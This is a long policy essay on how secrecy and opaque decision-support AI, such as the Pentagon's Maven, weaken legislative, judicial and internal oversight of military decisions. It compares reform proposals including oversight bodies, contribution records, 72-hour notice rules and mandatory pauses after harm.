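Classification hides what a security agency does from the public, but a lawyer or committee member with the right clearance can normally examine it. If the agency relied on a learned model, that person may find only an output that nobody can explain. Ashley Deeks, who has worked as a White House lawyer, describes this problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). Patel's review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), explains how the problem weakens each of the usual checks.

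Government lawyers advise officials before a strike, so they need to know why officials think that a building is military or that an attack is imminent. They can ask a human analyst. With a model, they may also need to know what data it was trained on. Deeks expects them to struggle to trace that data, especially if a contractor did the training. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A lawyer who sees the label "tank" on a winter image has no reason to ask about snow unless somebody has passed on those results.

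Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress. They can demand documents and interview staff, so secrecy is less of an obstacle for them, but they need preserved logs and people who can interpret them. American law also lets the defence secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating operational plans or intelligence matters on national security grounds, although the secretary must then inform Congress. Inspectors also don't always examine the most relevant question. The Pentagon inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven, for example, examined how officials managed the contracts. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and Patel notes that the administration has made sweeping cuts to oversight staff.

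Congressional committees are further removed from the analysis. Suppose the hypothetical warning system belonged to an American intelligence agency. One model picks 40 satellite images out of 10,000, an analyst studies those 40, and a language model cuts a paragraph from the analyst's draft. The finished report cites the images and some intercepted calls. Every citation is accurate, but nothing in the report shows that software chose the images or cut the text. The official who briefs the committee may not know either, particularly if another agency has merged the report with its own. Committee members can question the sources, but they have no reason to ask about the 9,960 images the analyst never saw.

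Deeks concludes that a committee may not know which incidents to investigate. Legislators might not learn why an AI-enabled weapon failed, whether autonomy contributed to civilian deaths, or whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report. She adds that they may not try very hard, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

The war with Iran supported both of her points. In March 2026 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told reporters that they lacked a clear picture of how the military was using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved a strike. He added that his plate was "full already" and that he was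 "not looking for detail like that."

Some of the most specific information has instead come from journalism and unrelated litigation. In June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer submitted a sworn statement in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Just Security, the officer disclosed that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The journalist Katrina Manson revealed in a book that the military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

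### Companies and allies as checks

Because the usual checks are weak, Deeks also considers what she calls nontraditional ones, including technology companies and foreign allies. A company can refuse to supply a model, attach conditions to it or warn the government about the model's faults. Before sharing intelligence or joining an operation, an ally can ask how a system works.

Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the agencies that buy from them, because the companies have pressed governments to adopt their products and warned against regulation. Deeks herself accepts that companies make the double black box worse, since they may be careless about training data, overstate how reliable a system is or refuse to share their algorithms with the government.

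She wrote in July 2025, before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal shows that she underestimated at least one company's willingness to object, but it does not show that objecting restrains a government. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. On 5 June 2026, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to prevent companies from disabling AI systems the agencies depend on, or materially changing them without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. A supplier can still object, but its managers answer to shareholders, and the government does not have to explain to them how it used the model. A company is therefore a poor substitute for a forum in Bovens's sense.

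Allies have more independence, but they can usually withhold only their own help. In November 2025, news organisations reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state denied the report. The strikes continued, and Just Security puts the death toll in the Caribbean and the Pacific at more than 200. Both Deeks and Patel are sceptical about a binding international agreement on national security AI. Patel is more patient, noting that the UN took 18 years after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to approve one of the main human rights treaties, which then took another ten to take effect.

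### The rules on decision-support systems

The best-known American rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that a person has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval both before development and before use.

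Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that decision-support systems fall outside the directive because they don't fire anything, and a person passes their recommendations on to a weapon. The directive's drafters could therefore assume that human judgment was intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this assumption flawed because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Oddly, the directive might require senior review for a drone that chose one vehicle to attack by itself, but would not require it for software that nominated 1,000 targets for piloted aircraft. A system that advised a president to start a war would be even further from what the directive covers.

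Even for weapons, the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Patel points out that it also doesn't settle who would be responsible if a system caused unlawful harm.

The rules covering AI beyond weapons changed in 2026. According to Patel, President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list each year the AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, and gave privacy and civil liberties offices a large part in overseeing them. Oversight staff had to report annually to the heads of their agencies, with public versions where practicable. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

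The new memorandum requires testing and defines a controllable system as one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct. It makes commanders and agency heads at every level of command accountable for obligations that concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but none of these obligations would catch a misleading forecast of a foreign invasion. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises the memorandum for offering only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

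NSPM-11 also gave officials 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, issue a policy for AI in national security systems and add a classified annex. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether they met it. If the new policy on decision-support systems is in the annex, the public may not find out about it.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. How the Pentagon may use those models therefore depends on the law. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading to a strike.

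The standards for intelligence reports come closer to addressing the problem of framing. After the failures over Iraq, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt rules for analysis, which are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from judgment and consider alternatives. It also defines terms for likelihood by ranges of probability, with "unlikely" meaning 20% to 45%. An analyst who applied this scale to the earlier flag, which was right 32% of the time, would have to call an invasion unlikely.

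These standards would have improved the invented minister's note a good deal. An analyst could reasonably take "methods" to include a model that selected the evidence. But the directive predates today's language models and contains no explicit duty to disclose their use. An analyst also can't describe a selection that happened before the material arrived. The directive governs the intelligence agencies' analysis, not a targeting display or a note drafted by a defence minister's own staff.

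Congress may soon fill part of the gap. The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the weapons directive to AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions about using force, including operational planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that a "big change", which is good evidence that the present rules don't cover such AI.

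### What courts decline to examine

American judges rarely decide whether the government had good grounds for using force. Under the political question doctrine, a court declines a case if the Constitution leaves the matter to the president or Congress, or if no legal standard exists for deciding it. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Officials said it was linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden, which its owners denied. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not consider whether the officials had been right, because that would mean second-guessing the president's reasons for the attack.

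A suit over the invented strike would probably end the same way, with the judges dismissing it before they had to consider how the warning system worked or whether it was accurate. In 2017 the same court dismissed a suit over a drone strike that had killed two men in Yemen. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion, and in a separate one she called congressional oversight of such strikes a joke.

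If a case did survive, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. The Supreme Court established the modern privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows asked for the accident report on a military plane crash. The Air Force argued that releasing the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment. A government could make the same argument about a model's logs, and a judge who read them might not understand them.

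Claimants must also show that the conduct they complain about injured them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who challenged a surveillance law, because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. Someone challenging the use of AI in a strike would face a similar difficulty if the military said it could not tell whether it had used AI, as it said of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

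Deeks is more hopeful about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves surveillance of individuals. She expects its judges to ask for the training data, parameters and error rates of any AI system behind an application. Patel is not sure they would ask unless Congress required the government to provide this information. Much surveillance doesn't need an individual order. Under one programme, the government targeted the communications of nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024, and the court reviews only the programme's general rules. The court also has no jurisdiction over decisions about war.

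Judges have learned more about military AI from commercial disputes. Anthropic's lawsuits put the government's four-page memorandum before a court, and the xAI case produced the statement about Grok. A company can overcome obstacles that stop a bereaved family because it can show that a government decision cost it money, but it will present only evidence that helps its own case.

Courts in parliamentary systems are often cautious too. In December 2002 English judges refused to rule on whether invading Iraq would be lawful without another UN resolution. Since 2013 they have been able to hear secret evidence in closed civil hearings, with a security-cleared advocate representing the excluded claimant. This deals with secrecy better than *Reynolds* did, but the advocate can't normally discuss the evidence with the claimant, who may be the only person able to spot a mistake in it.

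### Votes on war and access to operations

A legislature can oversee a war by voting on it beforehand, or by examining particular operations before or after they happen. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, compared oversight bodies in six democracies to see which could lawfully receive notice of an autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorisation. They concluded that none could, except possibly the US congressional intelligence committees. The table adds the rules on votes, which their study does not cover.

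| Country | Vote before using force abroad | Oversight body's access to current operations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress can declare war, but presidents often act first and report within 48 hours | Intelligence committees must receive notice of covert action |
| Britain | By convention MPs debate first, but no law requires a vote | Limited, and mostly dependent on the prime minister or the agencies |
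| Germany | Parliament must consent, except in an emergency | Intelligence panel does not oversee the armed forces |
| France | No prior vote; parliament must authorise operations beyond four months | Excluded by law, along with the instructions for them |
| Australia | No vote required | Excluded by law, along with past and planned operations |
| India | No vote required | Defence committee has no legal right to classified briefings |

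Malik and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain in which governments let legislators see secret material on condition that they did not second-guess current operations. The law that grants access therefore often excludes the most urgent matters. This account is persuasive in general and fits the French and Australian provisions well, but the statutes show that some important details in the study are wrong.

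For the United States, the study contrasts a duty to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations with a quarterly briefing on cyber operations. It overlooks sections 395 and 396 of Title 10 of the US Code, which require written notice within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations and of the use of approved cyber weapons. Congressional committees are therefore better informed about cyber operations than the study suggests. They may be less well informed about air strikes, because the 48-hour rule for lethal operations mainly covers those outside a declared theatre of active conflict. Committees receive both kinds of notice after the operation.

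In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee can consider an operational matter if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister can also ask the committee to look at a matter, and the agencies and departments can volunteer information. The government could use these other routes to allow scrutiny of a current operation, but the committee can't insist on it. Malik and colleagues treat the first route as the only one, so their criticism holds only in a milder form.

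The study also records Germany's intelligence panel as having no power to compel evidence, but the law on the panel lets it demand files, enter offices and question staff, subject to some grounds for refusal. Malik and colleagues had reason to doubt this part of their table, because when they had a language model repeat the exercise three times, the runs agreed closely on most questions but poorly on the power to compel evidence.

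They are right that the panel does not cover the German armed forces, but the Bundestag's Defence Committee does. The constitution gives it the powers of a committee of inquiry, which it used after a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in September 2009, killing many civilians. The committee questioned the colonel, ministers and Chancellor Angela Merkel. In Australia, an independent inspector-general can examine intelligence operations that the parliamentary committee can't. So even where the intelligence committee is weak, other bodies outside the agencies may be able to investigate.

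Germany also has the strongest rule on votes. The government must obtain the Bundestag's consent before sending soldiers into armed operations abroad. Its request must state the mission, legal basis, area, duration, cost and number of soldiers. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought consent in 2003, when German crews helped to fly NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey as the Iraq war approached. The planes were unarmed, but the court held that their part in a possible armed conflict was enough to require consent. By that reasoning, gathering information can bring a deployment under parliament's control. The Pentagon's weapons directive contains no such principle. However, the German government does not have to explain in its request how it knows what it claims.

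British MPs have a say in military action by convention, not by law. In August 2013 they defeated a government motion on military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister gave up the plan. In April 2018 another prime minister ordered air strikes in Syria without asking MPs first. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires the president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, or 90 if the troops need time to withdraw. Presidents have read the law narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing in Libya after 60 days, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

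All three countries make some allowance for emergencies, and a machine's warning could trigger it. If the invented system warns that an invasion is hours away, a German government can act first and ask for consent afterwards, a British prime minister can skip the debate, and an American president can claim the power to repel a sudden attack. A false alarm could therefore remove the prior vote at which somebody might have questioned it. Members would probably rely on a summary of the same warning, so a vote would not be a complete safeguard, but it would allow more time for the analyst's dissent to become known.

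### The hearing of 16 September 2026

In September, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, led by Democrat James McGovern and Republican Chris Smith, held a public hearing on military AI and human rights. The agenda included decision-support systems, civilian protection and gaps in the law. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that use AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

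The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, all from outside the government. They include Steven Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. No one from the Pentagon or Palantir was listed. The commission has no authority over legislation or the defence budget. The hearing put informed criticism on the public record, and its bipartisan leadership suggests that the worry is not confined to one party. But it did not provide accountability in Bovens's sense, because the people who used the systems weren't there to explain themselves.

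Committees with more power have heard from officials directly. In March, Senator Mark Kelly asked Pentagon officials at a Senate Armed Services hearing whether they were using AI to choose targets in Iran, and how far humans were involved before a strike, according to his office's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief told the House Armed Services Committee in written testimony that the number of Maven users had grown fourfold and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). He described Maven as a single display for decision-makers from the White House to the field. A committee that wanted to know whether AI was influencing strategy as well as individual strikes could have started by asking what the display shows the White House and what it leaves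 out.

### Is the present system good enough?

Defenders of present practice point out that people still make the decisions. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that the department follows the law. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House committee, told NOTUS that a human is always involved in the decision to use a weapon. Commanders are accountable for unlawful strikes whatever software they use, and an elected president heads the chain of command. On this view, AI is another source of advice for generals, and Congress has never regulated how they take it.

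Wittman may be right, but his chairman said he lacked the detail to know. Wittman's assurance also doesn't address the problem of framing.

The argument about speed is stronger. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators AI gives an advantage in everything from battlefield awareness to targeting, and that the United States has to stay ahead. If an enemy can find and strike a target within hours, a rule that adds days of review could get soldiers killed. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight of AI planning tools but warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawmakers may be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improves. These are good reasons not to require a committee's approval before each use, but they are weak objections to keeping logs and examining them later. They also matter less for most decisions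 to start a war, where the law and common sense often favor a few days' delay.

Secrecy also has value. An enemy who learned that a system recognised few tanks in snow could wait for snow. Each additional person who knows of such a weakness could leak it, and officials may be less frank with a committee that publishes a lot. These risks justify briefing the committee in closed session, but they don't justify leaving it uninformed. Patel notes that the government has released edited opinions of the surveillance court on programmes it had long hidden, which has helped the public judge some of those programmes. She suspects that agencies could disclose more about AI than people assume.

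More reporting would not fix everything. Patel asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate technical material if they had it. She also points out that notification rules assume separate, identifiable actions. A system that supports commanders may run day and night, and nobody would know which of its millions of outputs to report.

Congress already has considerable power over the executive. It controls the Pentagon's budget, can subpoena witnesses and can write conditions into the annual defence law, as both chambers' committees proposed to do in June. Rogers didn't need a new statute to demand a classified briefing on Maven. His committee lacks some information because secrecy or the software hides it, and some because the committee hasn't insisted on being told.

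## Proposals for making machine-shaped decisions answerable

A committee that demands a briefing on an AI system will learn little unless someone in government knows what the software did and has kept the evidence. Reformers have therefore proposed changes inside ministries as well as new powers for legislatures. Five questions help compare these proposals: who answers for a decision, what that person can know about the machine's part in it, whether they can stop it, whom they answer to, and what happens to them if their answer is inadequate.

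### An oversight body that answers for the machine

Mitja Sienknecht (2024), a political scientist at the European University Viadrina in Germany, argues that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its part in a decision about war, so responsibility has to lie with the people and institutions around it. Under her solution, which she calls proxy responsibility, one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or machine that can't bear it, much as a dog's owner does when the dog bites a visitor. She argues that more autonomous machines need more of these relationships. One office might answer for software that sorts satellite images, while a system that responded to cyber attacks by itself might need named people to answer for its data, its limits and its activation.

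Sienknecht's later article, *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, proposes an AI oversight body to make this possible. Her brief in Erskine's policy report lists as members experts from civil society, law, ethics and technology, along with developers, integrators and decision-makers. The body would be part of the military's structure, beside the existing offices rather than above them, with strong links to politics, law and business. It would advise the people deciding whether to use force. In the invented ministry, its members might answer for whether anyone had tested the warning system on exercises, what the 90% measured and how the briefing note presented that figure, while the minister would still answer for ordering the strike.

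A standing body is more practical than Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit, in which individuals volunteer to accept responsibility for whatever a weapon does. Its members would have expertise and a place in the process, so they would have some means of keeping a promise to take responsibility.

Members of the oversight body could still become appointed scapegoats. The body Erskine and Miller describe is advisory, so it could not stop a minister from using a system it distrusted. Members who accepted responsibility for the machine without that power would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and after a mistaken strike the minister could say that the experts had approved the system. The mixed membership could also help members avoid blame. If developers, officials and outside critics all agree on vague advice, each can say that the others wanted it that way. The developers would also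 be judging their own product. The body would therefore need oversight itself. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research suggesting that human overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

British rules on public spending could be a model for protecting the members of an AI oversight body while still holding them accountable. The most senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If this official considers a minister's spending plan improper or poor value, the official asks for a written direction. The minister can then go ahead but takes responsibility for the decision, and the official sends the direction to the public auditor. The head of an AI oversight body could similarly sign a statement that a system was fit for a particular use. A minister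 who wanted to use the system without that statement would have to say so in writing, with a copy to a parliamentary committee. The minister would then be responsible for overruling the warning, though the head would still be responsible for any careless testing.

The copy to parliament matters because Sienknecht presents the body as a mechanism for democratic oversight. Experts who are appointed by a defence ministry and report only to it do not answer to voters or their representatives.

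### Rules for the ministry

Sienknecht's brief is one of 19 in the report, which came out of a 2022–2025 research project at the Australian National University. Several of the others propose measures that would help an oversight body. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend that governments document what the software does and what the people working with it do, since users often misunderstand or exaggerate the software's role. They also want trained experts to assess the risks and specify in advance which events would require a new assessment, perhaps under an independent regulator like those for nuclear power.

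Ashley Deeks recommends contracts that give the government a clear view of a supplier's data, its training methods and the system's limits. She also wants governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, and suggests reviews of civilian casualties as a possible model. She warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people.

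Benjamin Zala's recommendation is the easiest to enforce. He would let officials use AI-assisted warnings only for certain purposes, such as calculating how to move out of the way of an attack. The invented ministry could have applied the same principle by letting an alarm trigger an alert or a reconnaissance flight, but never be the main justification for a strike.

Erskine's brief recommends that governments teach leaders that these systems' outputs are "data-driven guesses", and build reminders of this into the software. That would help somewhat, but even a leader who understands statistics perfectly can't weigh doubts that someone removed before the information reached them.

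### A record of what the machine contributed

Declarations about human responsibility "do not themselves restrain machines", as Khachatryan puts it in an article for the Center for International Policy, a Washington think tank. Somebody has to be able to find out later what each person and each piece of software did. Engineers' logs help, but they usually stay with the engineers. A more useful record would travel with the assessment to everyone who relied on it, and would include:

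- how much material the software searched, what it selected and by what rule
- the version of the model, its settings and the exact question that someone asked it
- any text the software wrote or cut, with the earlier drafts
- the name of anyone who disagreed, and the disagreement in their own words
- what the decision-maker saw, and when

The ministry should not be able to alter this record afterwards, so a copy could go at once to an inspector general.

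Such a record has limits because, as Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis point out, nobody can audit certain steps inside a learned model. But an inspector could discover the missing dissent just by comparing two drafts of the briefing note, without knowing any machine learning theory. Much of a briefing's framing happens in steps like this one, which people can check.

Records also go missing, sometimes to the benefit of the people they would implicate. Erskine and Miller describe a proposal by Sarah Logan that does not depend on records. She looks to the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which allow judges to apportion responsibility without internal documents or certainty about what happened. Those judges often have no written order, so they infer what a commander knew from witnesses, patterns of events and the reports he normally received. An inquiry could use the same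 approach if a ministry had kept no log. This would be less reliable than using a log, but a ministry that expected such an inquiry would have less to gain by not keeping one.

### A second opinion from someone who has not seen the first

Yee-Kuang Heng, another contributor to the report, recommends that Australia's defence planners have a "challenge function" that routinely questions AI-enabled analysis, starting well before any crisis. The timing of the challenge also matters, because people find it hard to ignore a machine's answer once they have seen it. In a 2023 experiment led by the German radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced were right less than half the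 time when the suggestion was wrong.

A ministry could avoid this by having an analyst write down an assessment before seeing the system's. The earlier example, in which 45 of 140 flagged movements were invasions, shows how much this could help. Suppose the analyst is as accurate as the system and makes errors unrelated to the system's. Among the 140 flagged movements, the analyst would wrongly dismiss about 4.5 of the 45 invasions and correctly dismiss about 85.5 of the 95 exercises. When the system flags an invasion and the analyst judges it an exercise, the chance of invasion is therefore 4.5 ÷ 90, or 5%. This is the same as the chance before either assessment, because two equally accurate, independent assessments that disagree cancel each other out.

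An analyst who had seen the system's flag first would probably agree with it more often, but that agreement would be weaker evidence that the flag was right. The analyst also needs material that the system didn't choose, because someone who receives only the satellite images it picked may reach its conclusion without ever seeing its answer. A random sample of the other images and the neighbour's public announcements would help.

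This requires many skilled staff, and a ministry that bought the system to save on analysts may not have them. It could reserve second opinions for alarms that might lead to the use of force, which should be rare. A second language model told to argue the opposite case would need fewer staff, but if it came from the same supplier it might make the same errors as the first.

### Deeks's statute and joint committee

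All these measures would leave the government to scrutinize itself. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks proposes that Congress pass a framework statute for national security AI. Such a statute settles in advance who must approve the riskiest uses and which legislators must hear about them, without approving or banning particular systems.

Deeks's model is the law on covert action. The president must approve each covert action in writing and determine that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees before the operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the first notice to eight senior members of Congress. The president must also report significant changes to previously reported operations. Officials therefore can't later claim to have acted without the president's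 knowledge, and the president can't easily claim ignorance.

A similar law for AI would make clear who is responsible for a decision and to whom they must answer. Its reach would depend on how Congress defined a high-risk use. A definition centered on weapons would repeat the gap in the Pentagon's current directive, so the law would have to explicitly cover software that informs a decision to start a war. It would also have to require more than a signature, because presidents have signed approvals for covert actions that went badly, and a president can approve an AI system based on a misleading summary of its tests.

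Oversight of military and intelligence AI is split among several congressional committees, and Deeks proposes combining it in a joint committee of both chambers. Congress used a joint committee to oversee atomic energy from 1946 to 1977, and the law required the government to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Its members gained expertise that few other committees could match, but critics came to think it was too enthusiastic about nuclear power to police it. A joint committee on AI could likewise become too enthusiastic about the technology to oversee it well.

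### Notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify a committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber systems. The scheme covers systems that can act without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would tell the committee which targets were in scope and what collateral effects it foresaw. It would also confirm that it had identified the unit and commander responsible and assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. The underlying evidence could stay secret, and the committee would publish an edited finding.

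A government could satisfy such a rule with an empty form, so the committee could hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false summary is easy to write, but that it is much harder for several people to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this in secret oversight. They also discuss a well-known finding in political science that legislators prefer to wait for others to report problems rather than look for them themselves. With a dated notice, legislators would at least know when and where to look.

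The draft's designers point out a loophole in it. The duty begins once the government has completed its own finding about who is responsible, so a government could avoid the duty by never completing one. They would close the loophole by attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. For countries whose laws keep committees away from current operations, they recommend starting from Canadian law, which lets a minister block a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would also require governments to notify the committee at the start, even if it had to wait to investigate.

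The scheme would not have covered the hypothetical warning system, which was defensive and only gave advice. A strike could also begin and end within three days, and the notice would not explain how software had selected or summarised the evidence. A version for decisions to start a war would have to start from the decision to use force, whatever software was involved, and require a record of the machine's contribution to accompany the notice.

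### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress came closer to legislating on these questions in 2026 than it had before. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy.

Two provisions from the June committee versions bear most directly on who answers for AI-assisted decisions. The House committee's version would extend the weapons directive to AI that "materially" influences decisions about force. In the Senate committee, Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's (2026) *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

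Kelly's provision deals more with who is accountable than with what that person can know. The House wording is broader, because it could cover software that shapes a plan long before anyone approves a target. But the word "materially" will cause disputes. A ministry's lawyers could say that a model used to shorten a briefing did not materially influence the decision, even though a paragraph it left out might have changed it. Just Security concluded in July that the proposals before Congress still left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

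Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final law. A new text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from the two chambers normally explain a compromise. It also includes a trial of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems, which could make tampering harder but would not make anyone answer for a decision. The text was still a bill on that date, and negotiators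 can change or drop what either chamber has proposed. The June provisions on human judgment were therefore not binding in early December, and their wording could differ in any law that follows.

### A pause and an audit after grave harm

A mandatory pause, unlike any of these measures, would require the government to stop using a system that has just contributed to a disaster. If credible evidence linked an AI system to the deaths of many civilians, the armed forces would have to suspend the function involved, preserve the exact model and its data, and let independent auditors find the cause before using that function again.

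Armed forces already ground aircraft after serious accidents. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people on board, the US military grounded its whole Osprey fleet for about three months. After the Minab strike, by contrast, Central Command reportedly expanded its use of AI while the findings about the strike remained secret.

The rule would give officials a reason to finish an investigation, because they could not use the system again until they did. It would also give them a reason to deny that AI was involved, so the pause should apply unless records show that no AI was used. A military could then no longer benefit from not knowing whether it had used AI.

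The main objection is that a pause in wartime could lead to deaths. If Maven's target recommendations stopped for three months, commanders might use slower methods or older lists with worse errors. The pause should therefore cover only the function in doubt. After Minab, the military could have stopped the system from nominating buildings whose images were more than a few months old, while still using it to track missile launchers. A president could also have the power to lift a pause in an emergency, in writing and with notice to Congress.

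The table below compares the main proposals on the five questions.

| Proposal | Who answers | What they can know | Can they stop the decision? | Before whom | Consequence of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI oversight body | Its members, for the system | Tests, design and limits | No, it only advises | The ministry, unless a law adds parliament | None specified |
| Record of the machine's part | Whoever signs the assessment | What software selected, wrote or cut | No | Inspectors and inquiries | Depends on the inquiry |
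| Separate second opinion | The analyst, for that opinion | The evidence, but not the machine's answer | No, but it may change the minister's mind | The minister | Professional |
| Framework statute | The president or senior officials | What the approval process uncovers | Yes, by refusing approval | Congress | Political, including loss of funds |
| 72-hour notice | The government and its reviewers | Targets and expected side effects | No | A committee with access to secrets | Questioning and a published finding |
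| Pause and audit | Those who want to resume use | The cause of the last failure | Only future uses | Independent auditors | Loss of the system |

Only proposals that take effect before a decision is made could stop or change it. Most of the proposals that bring in an outside body take effect afterwards, so a government would need some of each.

### Using AI to inspect AI

A more hopeful argument is that AI could make governments easier to scrutinise than they have ever been. The Senate committee that examined the Iraq estimates took about a year to produce its first report. A language model with access to the same files could compare every draft with the analysts' original comments in an afternoon and list each doubt that later drafts omitted.

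AI could also help release more records. In a pilot that began in 2022, the US State Department trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about declassifying diplomatic cables, and reported that the model's decisions matched the reviewers' at least 97% of the time. If a model handled the routine cases, reviewers could spend more time on the difficult ones.

These tools would be only as good as the files that ministries kept, and their own errors could mislead an inspector. A model that agrees with reviewers 97% of the time may still be wrong about the few cables that matter most. If the inspectors' model came from the supplier of the system they were inspecting, it might miss the same things as that system. Inspectors could reduce these risks by using the model to find passages for people to read, rather than to reach a verdict. The argument also depends on inspectors having access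 to AI, because a government that gives it only to its targeting staff will become harder to scrutinise.

### Speed, secrecy, expertise and systems that never stop

Osonde Osoba, who favours rules for military AI, describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures weaken deterrence because an enemy knows that the state will take longer to respond. This risk is real, but the proposals differ in how much delay they would add. Software can write the record as it works, and an analyst can form a second opinion while the system is still processing its data. Officials would notify a committee after the decision and approve a system long before it, so neither step would delay the decision itself.

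When leaders have only minutes, almost all the scrutiny has to happen in advance. Neil Renic, a researcher in Copenhagen, suggests virtual-reality exercises that shorten the time for a decision step by step to find the point at which people no longer exercise control. If the exercises showed that officials needed 20 minutes to question an alarm, a ministry would have good reason not to rely on a system that usually left them five. Erskine and Davis warn that an organisation may instead trim the time for checks until deference to the machine becomes part of its procedures.

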